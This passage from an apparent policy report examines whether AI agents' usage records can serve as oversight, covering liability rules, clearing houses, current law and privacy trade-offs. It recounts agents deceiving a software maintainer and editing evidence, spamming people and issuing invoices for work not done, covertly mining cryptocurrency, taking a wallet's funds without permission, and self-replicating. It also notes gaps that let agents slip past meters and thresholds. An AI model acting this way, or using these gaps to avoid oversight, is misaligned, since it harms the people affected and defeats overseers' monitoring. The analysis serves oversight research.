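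Hertha's results would be much weaker if the target were as rare as ten runs in a million. About 1% of its accounts were illicit, which implies that the banks wrongly flagged around 0.57% of innocent accounts when they worked alone and 0.52% with help. At those rates, a million agent runs would produce about 5,700 false alarms without sharing and 5,200 with it, and sharing would raise the number of unauthorised runs found from 4.4 to 4.9 of the ten. Investigators would still face more than 1,000 false alarms for each true one. If they could also check the permission record from the earlier example, about four true alarms and at most one false one would remain.

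## Harmful activity that usage records miss

An alarm based on usage records can only respond to use that somebody has metered. A runaway agent is likely to generate a lot of metered use, but unauthorised activity, such as opening the payroll file in the frost survey, may generate almost none. There is still a serious argument that resources give people leverage over every agent, because no agent can run without a computer.

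### Every agent needs computing power

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, call this the *resource constraint thesis*. They are two law professors and a philosopher, and their argument has four steps:

1. An agent pursues goals.
2. Whatever the goal, the agent needs resources to reach it, such as money, stock or a licence.
3. An AI agent also needs computing power to run at all. With more of it, the agent can run more copies and reason for longer. With none, it stops.
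4. Whoever controls these resources can therefore influence what the agent does.

The last step requires only that an agent recognise that it will fail at its task without resources, and so avoid actions that put them at risk. The agent doesn't have to fear being switched off. Arbel and colleagues propose that the law use this incentive through companies run by AI agents and owned by identifiable humans. If the agents did harm, a court could take the company's assets, which the agents need to reach their goals.

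For accounting to work as oversight, someone outside the agent's control must also meter its resources, and a harmful act must noticeably change the reading. These two steps don't follow from the first four. Someone who controls an agent's resources can stop it by cutting them off, but can't tell from the meter whether it is doing harm if harmless work would use about the same amount.

*How to Count AIs* opens with a fictional story that illustrates the gap. A household lets its AI assistant speed up the internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself and consults other companies' agents, and within 20 minutes they have a plan. Three months later, two FBI agents come to the house because the home network has been using the neighbours' connections, including a defence contractor's. The AI agents' 20 minutes of computing would hardly stand out on a bill.

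The argument is more convincing for large-scale activity. If an agent needs two rented processors at $3 an hour each, one copy costs $144 a day and a thousand copies cost $144,000. Somebody would probably notice that much money or hardware was missing. But many harmful acts need only one copy running for a few minutes.

### Harm that costs almost nothing

Suppose the agent in the frost survey deletes the merchant's customer database by mistake. The command takes about 50 tokens. If the database filled 500 gigabytes and storage costs 2 cents per gigabyte a month, the merchant's storage bill falls by $10 a month, so the deletion appears in the usage records as a small saving.

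Other harmful acts rely on free services. The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes a case there from July 2026. Staff had run a security challenge for agents 122 times on a simulated network, giving them internet access and switching off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unapproved actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent proposed a malicious change to a public software project on GitHub and invented several people to press a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

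Opening a GitHub account and proposing a change were free, so no supplier billed for them. The agent may have used many tokens planning this, but AISI had approved the run and would expect a hard challenge to use many. AISI's security team noticed the problem because data was leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the unapproved activity had begun up to three days earlier.

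### Misuse within an approved budget

A budget limits how much an agent spends, but not what it does. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an experiment in which seven models were each given $300 and a computer and told to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had earned nothing. They had spent only about $360 of their combined $2,100 on real-world transactions, and their model calls had cost around $2,800. They had also sent 2,797 spam emails and billed strangers $12,431.

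One model, Qwen 3.8, sent more than $12,000 of those invoices for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs cancelled them immediately. A spending cap would not have blocked them, because it limits only what an agent itself pays. Another model, Grok 4.5, collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from an online forum and sent them so much spam that one person complained publicly.

Qwen's email providers did detect from their own counts that it was sending too many messages, and they blocked it. Qwen turned to invoices only after that, and sent them through Stripe, a payment company that had no reason to know about the block. A shared record showing that other companies had just cut off the same agent would have given Stripe a good reason to look more closely, even though the agent stayed within its budget.

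The experiment shows that the amount an agent spends can be a poor guide to the harm it does. One of the seven models chose to do nothing for more than 40 hours, and both its inactivity and the invoices would have passed a check for low spending. The experiment doesn't show how often agents misbehave in ordinary work, since few employers would give an agent such an open-ended instruction.

### Mining on processors that were already paid for

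A supplier's usage records are also less informative when the agent's operator has reserved the hardware in advance. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how researchers affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba trained ROME, a model for running agents. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results.

Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic looked like attempts to reach other machines on the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital money by doing huge numbers of calculations. The team first suspected a wrong setting or an intruder, but the violations kept recurring at irregular intervals over several training runs.

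The researchers then compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent used tools and ran code, and the logs showed that the agent had started the steps that led to the traffic. The agent had also opened a remote-access connection to an outside computer. No one had prompted the agent to do any of this, and its tasks didn't require it.

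The agent did the mining on GPUs, processors it had diverted from the team's training. This raised the team's costs, but the diversion would have been hard to detect from a supplier's meter. Suppose a team reserves 100 GPUs for 10 hours. The supplier records 1,000 GPU-hours whether the agent diverts 50 of those GPU-hours or none. If the team extends the run by half an hour to make up for the lost work, its bill rises by 5%, which could have many innocent causes. The researchers report that their first warning came from security monitoring, not from their training curves, the graphs that show a model's progress.

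A meter inside the servers could record how much of each GPU's time every program used. This would make cryptocurrency mining much easier to find, provided somebody knew which programs were supposed to be running. But the company running the agent would normally keep this record, so another organisation could use it only if that company shared it.

People who run an open-weight model on their own hardware leave even fewer records with anyone else. Anybody can download such a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and run it without a model company counting the tokens. The only outside record may be of their electricity use, and two high-end GPUs use only about as much power as a portable heater.

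AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that closed models, which stay under their developers' control, are easier to monitor than open ones. It cites 2025 estimates that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones. If the gap is still about that size, people will be able to run models as capable as today's best closed ones on private hardware within about a year, and no model company will have records of that use.

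### Use that appears in someone else's records

When an agent uses stolen credentials, their owner is billed and may not notice if the amount is small. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports an incident from 26 June. OpenAI had asked an internal research model to update a cryptocurrency trading app. To test the app, the model needed digital coins for test network fees. When it failed to get free coins, it used a wallet that already contained some, without permission.

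The coins had little real-world value. As with a stolen API key, a record of the payment couldn't show that the model lacked permission, but a record of the model's permissions could have, regardless of the amount.

An agent might also take over a computer instead of paying for one. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) tested whether agents could break into another machine and leave a working copy of their own model there. An agent running on the open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 77 of 124 runs. In 9 of the other 47 (19%), it broke in and left a copy that responded.

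The experiment used machines with known security flaws, so the rate would be different elsewhere. The result still matters for accounting because no model company would meter the copy's use, which would appear only in the records of whoever owns or rents the machine. Someone renting it by the hour would pay the same as before. The model's size provides some protection, because it ran on two Nvidia H100 processors, and people are more likely to notice missing capacity on a machine like that than on an office computer.

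### Whether agents can pay for themselves

An agent with its own income could buy computing power openly. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, examine how close agents are to keeping themselves running without a human sponsor. They count an agent as self-funding when its expected revenue at least covers its costs:

*E*[*R*] ≥ *C*(model) + *C*(tools) + *C*(servers) + *C*(transactions) + *C*(retries)

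If such an agent pays in cryptocurrency, there may be no responsible party who receives a bill and questions it, but the supplier still has a record. Qu and colleagues call the hosting provider a choke point because it can shut the agent down no matter how much money the agent has.

An agent that can copy itself from one provider to another is harder to stop. It survives if it starts copies faster than people remove them:

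λ(spawn) > λ(takedown)

Suppose an agent starts three copies of itself a day and the providers together remove two, so the number of copies grows by one a day. If the providers shared their records, a provider that found one copy could help the others recognise the rest. If this raised removals to four a day, the number of copies would shrink.

There is little evidence so far that agents can earn enough to live on. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that made about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts, and a different system that costs about $1 an hour to run. A single agent that matched both figures would have this much left after a week:

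$200 − (168 × $1) = $32

It would still have to pay for any tools and transaction fees. The seven agents in Bottleneck Labs' experiment would have gone bankrupt.

But agents are quickly getting better at paid work. The Remote Labor Index tests them on real freelance projects, such as design and animation. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 fully completed 15.8% of the projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the index came out. An agent would also have to find clients and collect payment to make a living this way.

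AISI tests the relevant skills more directly with a set of evaluations called RepliBench. The tasks include passing a financial service's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud company. On 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models were succeeding more than 60% of the time. The models were best at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and keep their access.

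These tasks are simpler than replicating in the real world, and AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* warns that even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model could do that, or that it would try to without being asked. But the results are more than a year old, and the replication experiment with Qwen shows that an open-weight model can now complete the later steps at least sometimes.

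The 2025 results are mildly encouraging for accounting because models did best at the steps that leave the clearest records with other companies, such as opening an account and paying for a server. But this helps only if agents buy the resources they need, since an agent that steals them may leave a record only with the victim.

### What signatures and second records prove

The records may be wrong or incomplete. Zhang and colleagues warn that attackers may forge, alter, repeat, delay or withhold them, or use them to make consumption look larger or smaller than it was. Records can also disappear by accident, so the draft suggests storing them locally and having the recipient acknowledge each delivery.

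Digital signatures protect records against tampering, and a second party's independent record protects against other faults:

| Fault | Does checking the signature reveal it? | Does an independent second record reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody without the key altered a signed record | Yes | Yes, if the alteration affects the amount |
| The issuer signed a false amount | No | Yes, if the second party measured the same use |
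| The issuer left a record out | No | Yes, if the second party recorded that use |
| The issuer sent the same record twice | No, though a record number can | Yes |
| Both parties recorded the same false amount | No | No |
| Neither party metered the use | No | No |

Missing records are easy to overlook. If the merchant asks the server company for a week's records and receives only those from Monday to Thursday, every signature can be valid even though the records omit the two hundred machines the agent started on Friday.

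*Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) deals with this by requiring each export to state what period it covers and whether it is complete. If the software can't tell, it must mark the export as incomplete. Oswal and Cadeddu work for Aurite AI, which is developing such a system, and they admit that their own software once got this wrong. They also acknowledge that signing doesn't stop a company that holds the key from rewriting its own series of records, so someone else still needs a copy.

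People who are refused access usually read the error message and stop, but a runaway agent may try again thousands of times and fill the log with refused attempts. Oswal and Cadeddu therefore keep one entry for each type of action their system doesn't recognise and update it after each attempt. This keeps the log manageable but loses the details of individual attempts.

An agent may also be able to alter the evidence. When somebody publicly questioned the malicious code in the AISI case, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. As in Stoll's investigation, records that belong to another organisation are the safest.

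Even perfect records cover only the agents that pass through the system. Oswal and Cadeddu point out that the system cannot detect an agent that never identifies itself, and that these are the agents a company most needs to find. They suggest comparing several sources and looking for disagreements, such as a program using a credential that appears in none of the company's known code. They have built a tool for this but have not yet connected it to the rest of their system.

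### Records as evidence after the event

Records that raised no alarm can still be useful after someone notices the harm another way. Arbel and colleagues propose a system in which each action by an AI-run company would carry a digital signature. An investigator could trace the signature back through every delegation to the company and its human owner.

The two real investigations also depended on records. The ROME researchers could connect the mining to their agent because both the firewall and the training system had recorded times. At AISI, the alert led staff to one run, and a review of the records from all 122 runs found unapproved actions in nine others.

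However, AISI's staff were reading transcripts, which show what an agent did. They would have learned much less from records of quantity. Suppose the merchant's database disappears at 02:14, and three agents had access to it. The usage records show that the survey agent called a model several times between 02:10 and 02:16, while the other two had been idle since midnight. The survey agent is the obvious suspect, but the records don't prove that it deleted anything, and they don't show whether somebody had told it to.

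Companies can afford to keep usage records for longer than transcripts because the records are much smaller. A usage record might take up 500 bytes, while the text of a call with 100,000 tokens takes up around 400,000. Usage records also reveal less about customers and their business, though Zhang and colleagues warn that they can still be sensitive. A company might reasonably delete its transcripts after a month and keep its usage records for years. If a complaint arrived after three months, the usage records could show which suppliers the agent had used and when, and the investigator could ask those suppliers for any more detailed records they still had.

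In Arbel and colleagues' story, the small agents that examined the neighbours' networks have been gone for months by the time the FBI arrives. They ran on an open-weight model. If they ran on rented servers, a usage record could still lead investigators to the customer who paid, but if they ran on a home computer, there might be no outside record of them.

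## Who would share the records, pay the losses and act

Usage records can help stop a runaway agent only if someone who receives them wants to stop it and can. On a mobile network, the home operator meets both conditions because it has to pay for a thief's calls and can block the SIM card. Companies that sell to AI agents can also cut off a customer, but they may be earning money from the agent's mistake.

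### Who gains when a runaway agent stops

Suppose one company supplied all of the ledger agent's $50,000 of calls, and the computing cost it $30,000 (an invented figure). If the customer pays the bill, the company makes $20,000 from the mistake. Some customers will refuse to pay or go bankrupt, but the company still profits on average if it collects more than 60% of the amount it bills. A home operator hit by the same amount of fraud would only lose money.

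The incentive depends on how the company charges. Under a flat monthly fee, the seller bears the cost of every runaway call, so it has good reason to limit use. The Codex developer's subscription had an allowance that ran out, while the API, which charged by the token, kept accepting the scripts' requests. A seller whose processors are already fully used also gains little from a runaway agent, because the agent's calls displace those of other paying customers. A company known for surprise $50,000 bills may also lose business.

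The responsible party usually has the strongest reason to stop an agent when the party's own money is being wasted, but less reason when other people bear the harm. Reid and colleagues give the example of pricing agents that settle on high prices without being told to. The sellers who run the agents profit at shoppers' expense, so spending records wouldn't give them any reason to intervene.

### One $50,000 overrun under three liability rules

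A contract or a law could change these incentives by deciding who pays. The ledger agent spent about $833 a minute for an hour. Suppose its owner had set a $5,000 cap, which the agent reached after six minutes, but the provider's software failed to enforce it. Suppose also that the contract required the provider to deliver each usage record within five minutes. The records for the first 12 minutes arrived on time, but a fault delayed the rest until the hour was over.

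| Rule | Customer pays | Provider writes off | Provider's result after $30,000 of costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer pays for all use | $50,000 | $0 | $20,000 profit |
| The provider pays for use beyond a missed cap | $5,000 | $45,000 | $25,000 loss |
| The late reporter pays for use it reported late | $10,000 | $40,000 | $20,000 loss |

**If the customer pays for everything**, it has a strong reason to monitor the agent's resource use, and it knows what the agent was supposed to do. But it can't speed up the provider's records or fix the provider's cap, and the provider makes money by leaving both as they are. A customer whose key has been stolen is even worse off, because it pays for work it never asked for.

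**If the provider pays after a missed cap**, it has a reason to check the balance before each call. The Australian consultant with the $18,400 bill had a cap of $1,400, so Google would have had to pay about $17,000 under this rule. But in the example of the corrupt ledger entry, the customer would have no financial reason to stop the agent after the sixth minute, although it may be the only party that knows the entry is corrupt. A dishonest customer could also wait until its spending was just below the cap, send fifty calls at once and get most of them free. Making the customer pay a tenth of the excess would restore some of its incentive. In the ledger example, it would pay the $5,000 cap plus $4,500, or $9,500 in total.

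**If the late reporter pays**, both sides have a reason to be quick, as in roaming, but the provider can still profit from a runaway agent as long as it reports the agent's use promptly. If all the records had arrived within five minutes, the customer would have owed the full $50,000. The rule therefore works best when the customer has a person or program ready to act on the records.

Losses are harder to assign when an agent buys from several suppliers. The three caps in the frost survey let the agent spend $550 against a total budget of $400. If each supplier enforced its own cap and reported on time, none of them would owe the merchant anything for the extra $150. The rules also don't cover losses that never appear on a bill. The ledger agent also disrupted live transactions, and a refund for its model calls would not compensate anyone for that disruption.

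*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests a gentler use of liability for people who run their own agents. When deciding how much such a user owes for harm, a court or regulator could consider whether the user had adopted measures such as identifiers and activity logs. US health regulators already give some similar credit to companies that follow recognised security practices. This approach would encourage people to keep records even where no law requires it.

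### Bilateral exchange, a clearing house or a regulator's register

Whoever pays, somebody has to bring the records together. Companies could exchange them in pairs, send them to a shared clearing house or file them with a regulator:

| Arrangement | Who sees what | Who can suspend the agent | If a company stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral exchange | Each supplier sees its own records and its partner's | Each supplier, on its own systems | Its records stay separate, and other pairs carry on |
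| Clearing house | The clearing house sees all members' records, and members see its warnings | The members, unless their contract lets the clearing house order a pause | Purchases from that company are missing |
| Regulator's register | The regulator sees whatever the law makes suppliers file | A supplier, on its own initiative or on the regulator's order | A domestic company breaks the law, but a foreign one may be out of reach |

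With a bilateral exchange, the data company and the server company in the frost survey could discover that picture orders and machine rentals were rising together, but they would still know nothing about the model calls. The number of bilateral agreements also grows quickly as more companies take part. If every pair among 300 companies signed one, they would need 300 × 299 ÷ 2 = 44,850.

A clearing house needs only 300 connections, and it could group all the purchases under one task number. Each member could still decide whether to act, much as roaming operators keep their own obligations when they use a clearing house. Reid and colleagues describe a stronger version for shared systems, with automatic *circuit breakers* that first slow agents down and pause the whole system only if total use keeps rising. They advise keeping the trigger levels secret so that agents can't stay just below them.

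Missing members weaken a clearing house disproportionately. If 80% of suppliers join, and an agent picks its three suppliers without regard to membership, all three will be members only about 51% of the time (0.8³). At 50% membership, the figure falls to about 13%. Someone who wants to avoid attention can also choose non-members. Members could respond by refusing agents that lack an approved identity. *Visibility into AI Agents* proposes using sellers of tools and services as enforcers in this way, but warns that an agent may evade the check by using a website as a person would.

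There is some evidence that competitors will cooperate when they all lose money to the same people. Reid and colleagues cite a 2025 trial in which 13 banks working with Swift, the bank messaging network, improved fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data. AI suppliers have less reason to join a scheme that would mainly save their customers money.

A regulator can require companies to take part, but it is unlikely to read a filing and issue an order in time to stop an agent that spends $833 a minute. A register would be more useful for tracing agents after an incident, or for finding a customer who keeps moving a harmful operation between suppliers. It would cover only countries whose laws require it.

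None of these arrangements gives anyone the power to stop an agent everywhere. Reid and colleagues find that no party on the open internet can enforce a shutdown across all the systems an agent may have reached. They add that a company that halted a shared system might not be legally protected against claims for the interruption.

### Acting on an alarm that may be false

The fear of such claims matters because most alarms based on usage would be false. Let *s* be the share of alarms that are true, *S* the loss that a suspension prevents when the alarm is true, and *W* the damage it does when the alarm is false. Suspending the agent is worthwhile on average if:

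*s* × *S* > (1 − *s*) × *W*

Suppose each true alarm saves $50,000. If 9% of alarms are true, as in the earlier example with 1,000 runaways in a million runs, suspension saves money overall only if a false alarm costs less than about $4,900. If one alarm in a thousand is true, the limit is about $50, and interrupting the merchant's national survey for a day could easily cost more. If a permission record raised the share of true alarms to 90%, the limit would be $450,000.

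The calculation also holds only if the same party gets the benefit and bears the cost. If the customer must pay for everything, the supplier doesn't get the $50,000, but it loses the sale and an angry customer may sue. So even a supplier with excellent records would have little reason to act on them.

Suspension can also shut down more than necessary. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) judged in *Governing Through the Cloud* that companies renting out computing power could easily shut off an account but couldn't shut off a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. A server company might therefore have to stop the merchant's website to stop the survey agent.

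A short pause does less damage. *Visibility into AI Agents* suggests that the company running an agent could pause a suspicious activity until it confirms the user's approval, as a bank does with an unusual card payment. Triggers might include large transactions, heavy use of computing power and starting many sub-agents. If asking the merchant takes ten minutes, the national survey finishes ten minutes late, and a runaway agent stops as soon as the merchant says no. The method depends on somebody being available to answer, and on the question reaching the merchant instead of the agent.

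### Proposals for record keepers and shared infrastructure

Heim and colleagues want companies that rent out computing power to act as intermediaries for governments, much as banks help enforce laws against money laundering. These companies would secure their systems, keep records, verify what large customers report about their work, and cut off customers who break the rules. Record keeping is the easiest of these jobs because the companies already collect much of the data for billing.

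One part of the proposal, *compute accounting*, resembles the usage records in the frost survey. A simple estimate of a customer's use is:

operations = processors × top speed × time × share of capacity used

Suppose a customer rents 1,000 processors for 10 hours. Each can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the customer uses 40% of their capacity. The total is:

1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 36,000 × 0.4 = 1.44 × 10²² operations

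Counters on the processors can give a more exact figure, and the pattern of activity helps to distinguish training a model from running one. In one set of experiments, programs classified AI workloads by type of model with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues warn, however, that even a 5% error rate may be too high if each mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

The proposal is aimed mainly at the largest AI systems. Heim and colleagues discuss a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for training a model, nearly 7,000 times the total in the example. They also exclude services that sell access to ready-made models, although they note that similar methods could apply to them. The scheme would therefore not cover the ledger agent's 15,000 paid calls. Extending it to ordinary agents would mean monitoring many more customers, most of them doing nothing of interest to a regulator.

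Heim and colleagues recognise that a customer could split work among several suppliers to stay below a threshold, just as criminals split bank deposits. They recommend standard reports that regulators can add up. They also worry that some cloud companies develop AI themselves or have close financial ties to developers. The cloud company and the developer then both profit from fast progress, so they have a reason to agree on false reports. Heim and colleagues consider remedies including outside inspections, protection for whistleblowers and limits on such partnerships. For an agent that runs on its maker's own servers, the two sets of records may not be independent.

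*Visibility into AI Agents* considers tracking agents rather than processors, using identifiers that show who is behind an agent, monitoring while the agent works, and logs for later investigation. A model company can monitor an agent without storing what it sees, so it could still warn a business that forbids it to keep logs. But it would then have no logs to compare with another supplier's records afterwards.

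*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that such measures need shared systems outside the agents themselves, just as websites need common security protocols. These systems would attribute actions to people or organisations, shape how agents deal with one another, and detect and repair harm. Usage records could help with attribution and with detecting and repairing harm, but somebody would have to pay for systems that largely benefit others.

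*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) proposes that governments support standards for identifiers that show which developer is accountable. In the frost survey, an investigator might use such an identifier to find the company that built the agent, but would still need to find the merchant who had set it to work.

Reid and colleagues describe how organisations with a common agreement could investigate together, though they make no policy recommendations. Each organisation would sign a log of its own agents' actions, and a shared identity system would let investigators link the logs. The signatures would make it harder for an organisation to change its account of events later.

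### What the law requires now

No current rule in the United States or the European Union appears to require companies to share AI agents' usage records with one another. The closest US rules govern access to advanced chips. A 2023 executive order would have made cloud companies identify foreign customers and report those who trained very large models, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

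In January 2026 the United States began to consider some chip exports to China case by case. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains that exporters must meet conditions including checks on customers' identities and safeguards on remote access. Exporters must also give the government lists of intended remote users connected with China and several other countries, but these lists do not identify the agents those customers run.

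A second rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by renting computers in third countries.

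Suppose a data centre in Malaysia rents servers to a local company with a Chinese parent. To know whether it needs a licence, the data centre has to find out who owns the customer and how much computing power the customer gets. It has no similar reason to ask which agent used the servers or whether the use was a mistake. If the ledger agent's owner had no link to the listed countries, the agent could spend $50,000 in an hour there without raising any question under the licence requirement.

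European law covers agents more directly but also has gaps. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI Agents* that most agents count as AI systems under the EU's AI Act. But most of the Act's duties apply only to systems that it classes as high-risk because of their intended use. An agent that decides who gets a university place could be high-risk, while one that buys satellite pictures probably isn't. Lawmakers have also delayed the high-risk duties until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Those duties include automatic logging, but logging one system's operation doesn't require a buyer and its suppliers to exchange records.

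Gardhouse and colleagues also see a problem in how the Act divides responsibility among the companies that make a model, those that build a system from it and those that deploy the system. Each may lack information that another holds, and regulators who inspect periodically are poorly equipped to intervene in what an agent is doing. Shared usage records could give companies some of the information they lack, but a regulator would still need the authority and staff to act on them.

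### Objections to sharing, and what the replies cost

The frost survey's records contain no personal messages, but they could still hurt the merchant. A rival who learned that the merchant was buying pictures of one county after a frost could guess that seed would soon be in demand there. If a person used an agent to shop, book doctor's appointments and manage money, the agent's records would describe much of their life. *Visibility into AI Agents* warns that governments and companies could abuse this information, especially since a few companies provide most rented computing power.

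Suppliers also have secrets to protect, because a competitor could use records of what their customers buy to see which ones are worth pursuing. Sharing detailed prices could help suppliers keep prices high. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations in which profit margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three sellers after the sellers adopted pricing software, although the programs had no direct way to communicate. A clearing house that gave members one another's prices would make such coordination easier.

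Small companies might also suffer if large suppliers accepted only agents from approved providers. Heim and colleagues expect their own scheme to have a limited effect on competition because it covers only customers whose work costs tens of millions of dollars or more. That reason wouldn't apply to a scheme that included small businesses such as a seed merchant.

**Summaries** are the simplest reply. The draft by Zhang and colleagues allows them, and also lets companies label each kind of measurement by how sensitive it is. The cost to detection depends on the period. Suppose a company normally spends $1 million a month, evenly spread, and a runaway agent adds $50,000 in one hour:

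| Period of the summary | Normal total | Total with the runaway agent | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour | $1,389 | $51,389 | 37 times normal |
| Day | $33,333 | $83,333 | 2.5 times normal |
| Month | $1,000,000 | $1,050,000 | 5% above normal |

Hourly totals make the agent obvious but reveal the company's working pattern. Monthly totals hide both.

*Visibility into AI Agents* also mentions *differential privacy*, a method that adds random noise to a total so that nobody can tell how much any one person or company contributed. In a common version, the typical noise equals the largest contribution to be hidden, divided by a privacy setting, ε. Hiding contributions of up to $50,000 at ε = 1 therefore takes typical noise of $50,000. The method can reveal a rise in spending across thousands of customers, but because it is designed to hide each contributor, it will also hide one runaway agent.

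**Pseudonyms** replace the merchant's name with a code. If all three suppliers use the same code, they can connect the five picture orders to the twenty machine rentals, but anyone with the records can follow the merchant's activities. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend limiting where a code applies or changing it from time to time. With a different code at each supplier, the suppliers can no longer connect the orders to the rentals. With a new code every day, the clarification loop that cost $47,000 over eleven days would look like eleven unrelated agents, each spending about $4,300. A clearing house could keep the list that connects the codes, but everyone would then have to trust it.

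An agent could also stay anonymous until somebody reports harm. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes tracing an agent with a *canary*, a distinctive piece of text placed where the agent will read it. The company that provides the agent then searches its records for the text to find the user's account. Simple canaries worked almost perfectly in tests with agents whose users weren't trying to hide. A version based on meaning also survived paraphrasing and other attempts to remove it. This method avoids a universal register, but it works only if the provider has the text to search and somebody has already noticed the agent.

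**Selective disclosure** lets a company prove one fact without revealing the rest. In Reid and colleagues' example, an agent proves it has enough money for a purchase without showing its bank balance. The merchant's agent could prove to the data company that an order fits within the task's total budget. This check would stop the second order of pictures if the budget were $400, but all five orders would pass if it were $2,000, because the check doesn't detect repetition. Each proof covers only a fact that somebody thought to check in advance, so the method is weak against new kinds of misbehaviour.

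Heim and colleagues describe hardware that could check private data and release only the result. In principle, it could search all three suppliers' records for repeated orders without showing any supplier the others' data. They caution that nobody has fully tested these techniques for overseeing AI in real operation, and somebody would still have to choose what to search for.

Regulators could also limit who sees identities and when. *Visibility into AI Agents* recommends giving each party only as much detail as it needs, with names available for specific investigations or especially risky activity. It cites the US regulator of futures markets, which collects the identities of traders above a certain size to add up their positions across accounts and brokers. A similar rule for agents would spare the seed merchant and still reveal a large operation spread over many suppliers. It would miss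 the payroll file, as well as a small agent until the harm was large enough to cross the threshold.
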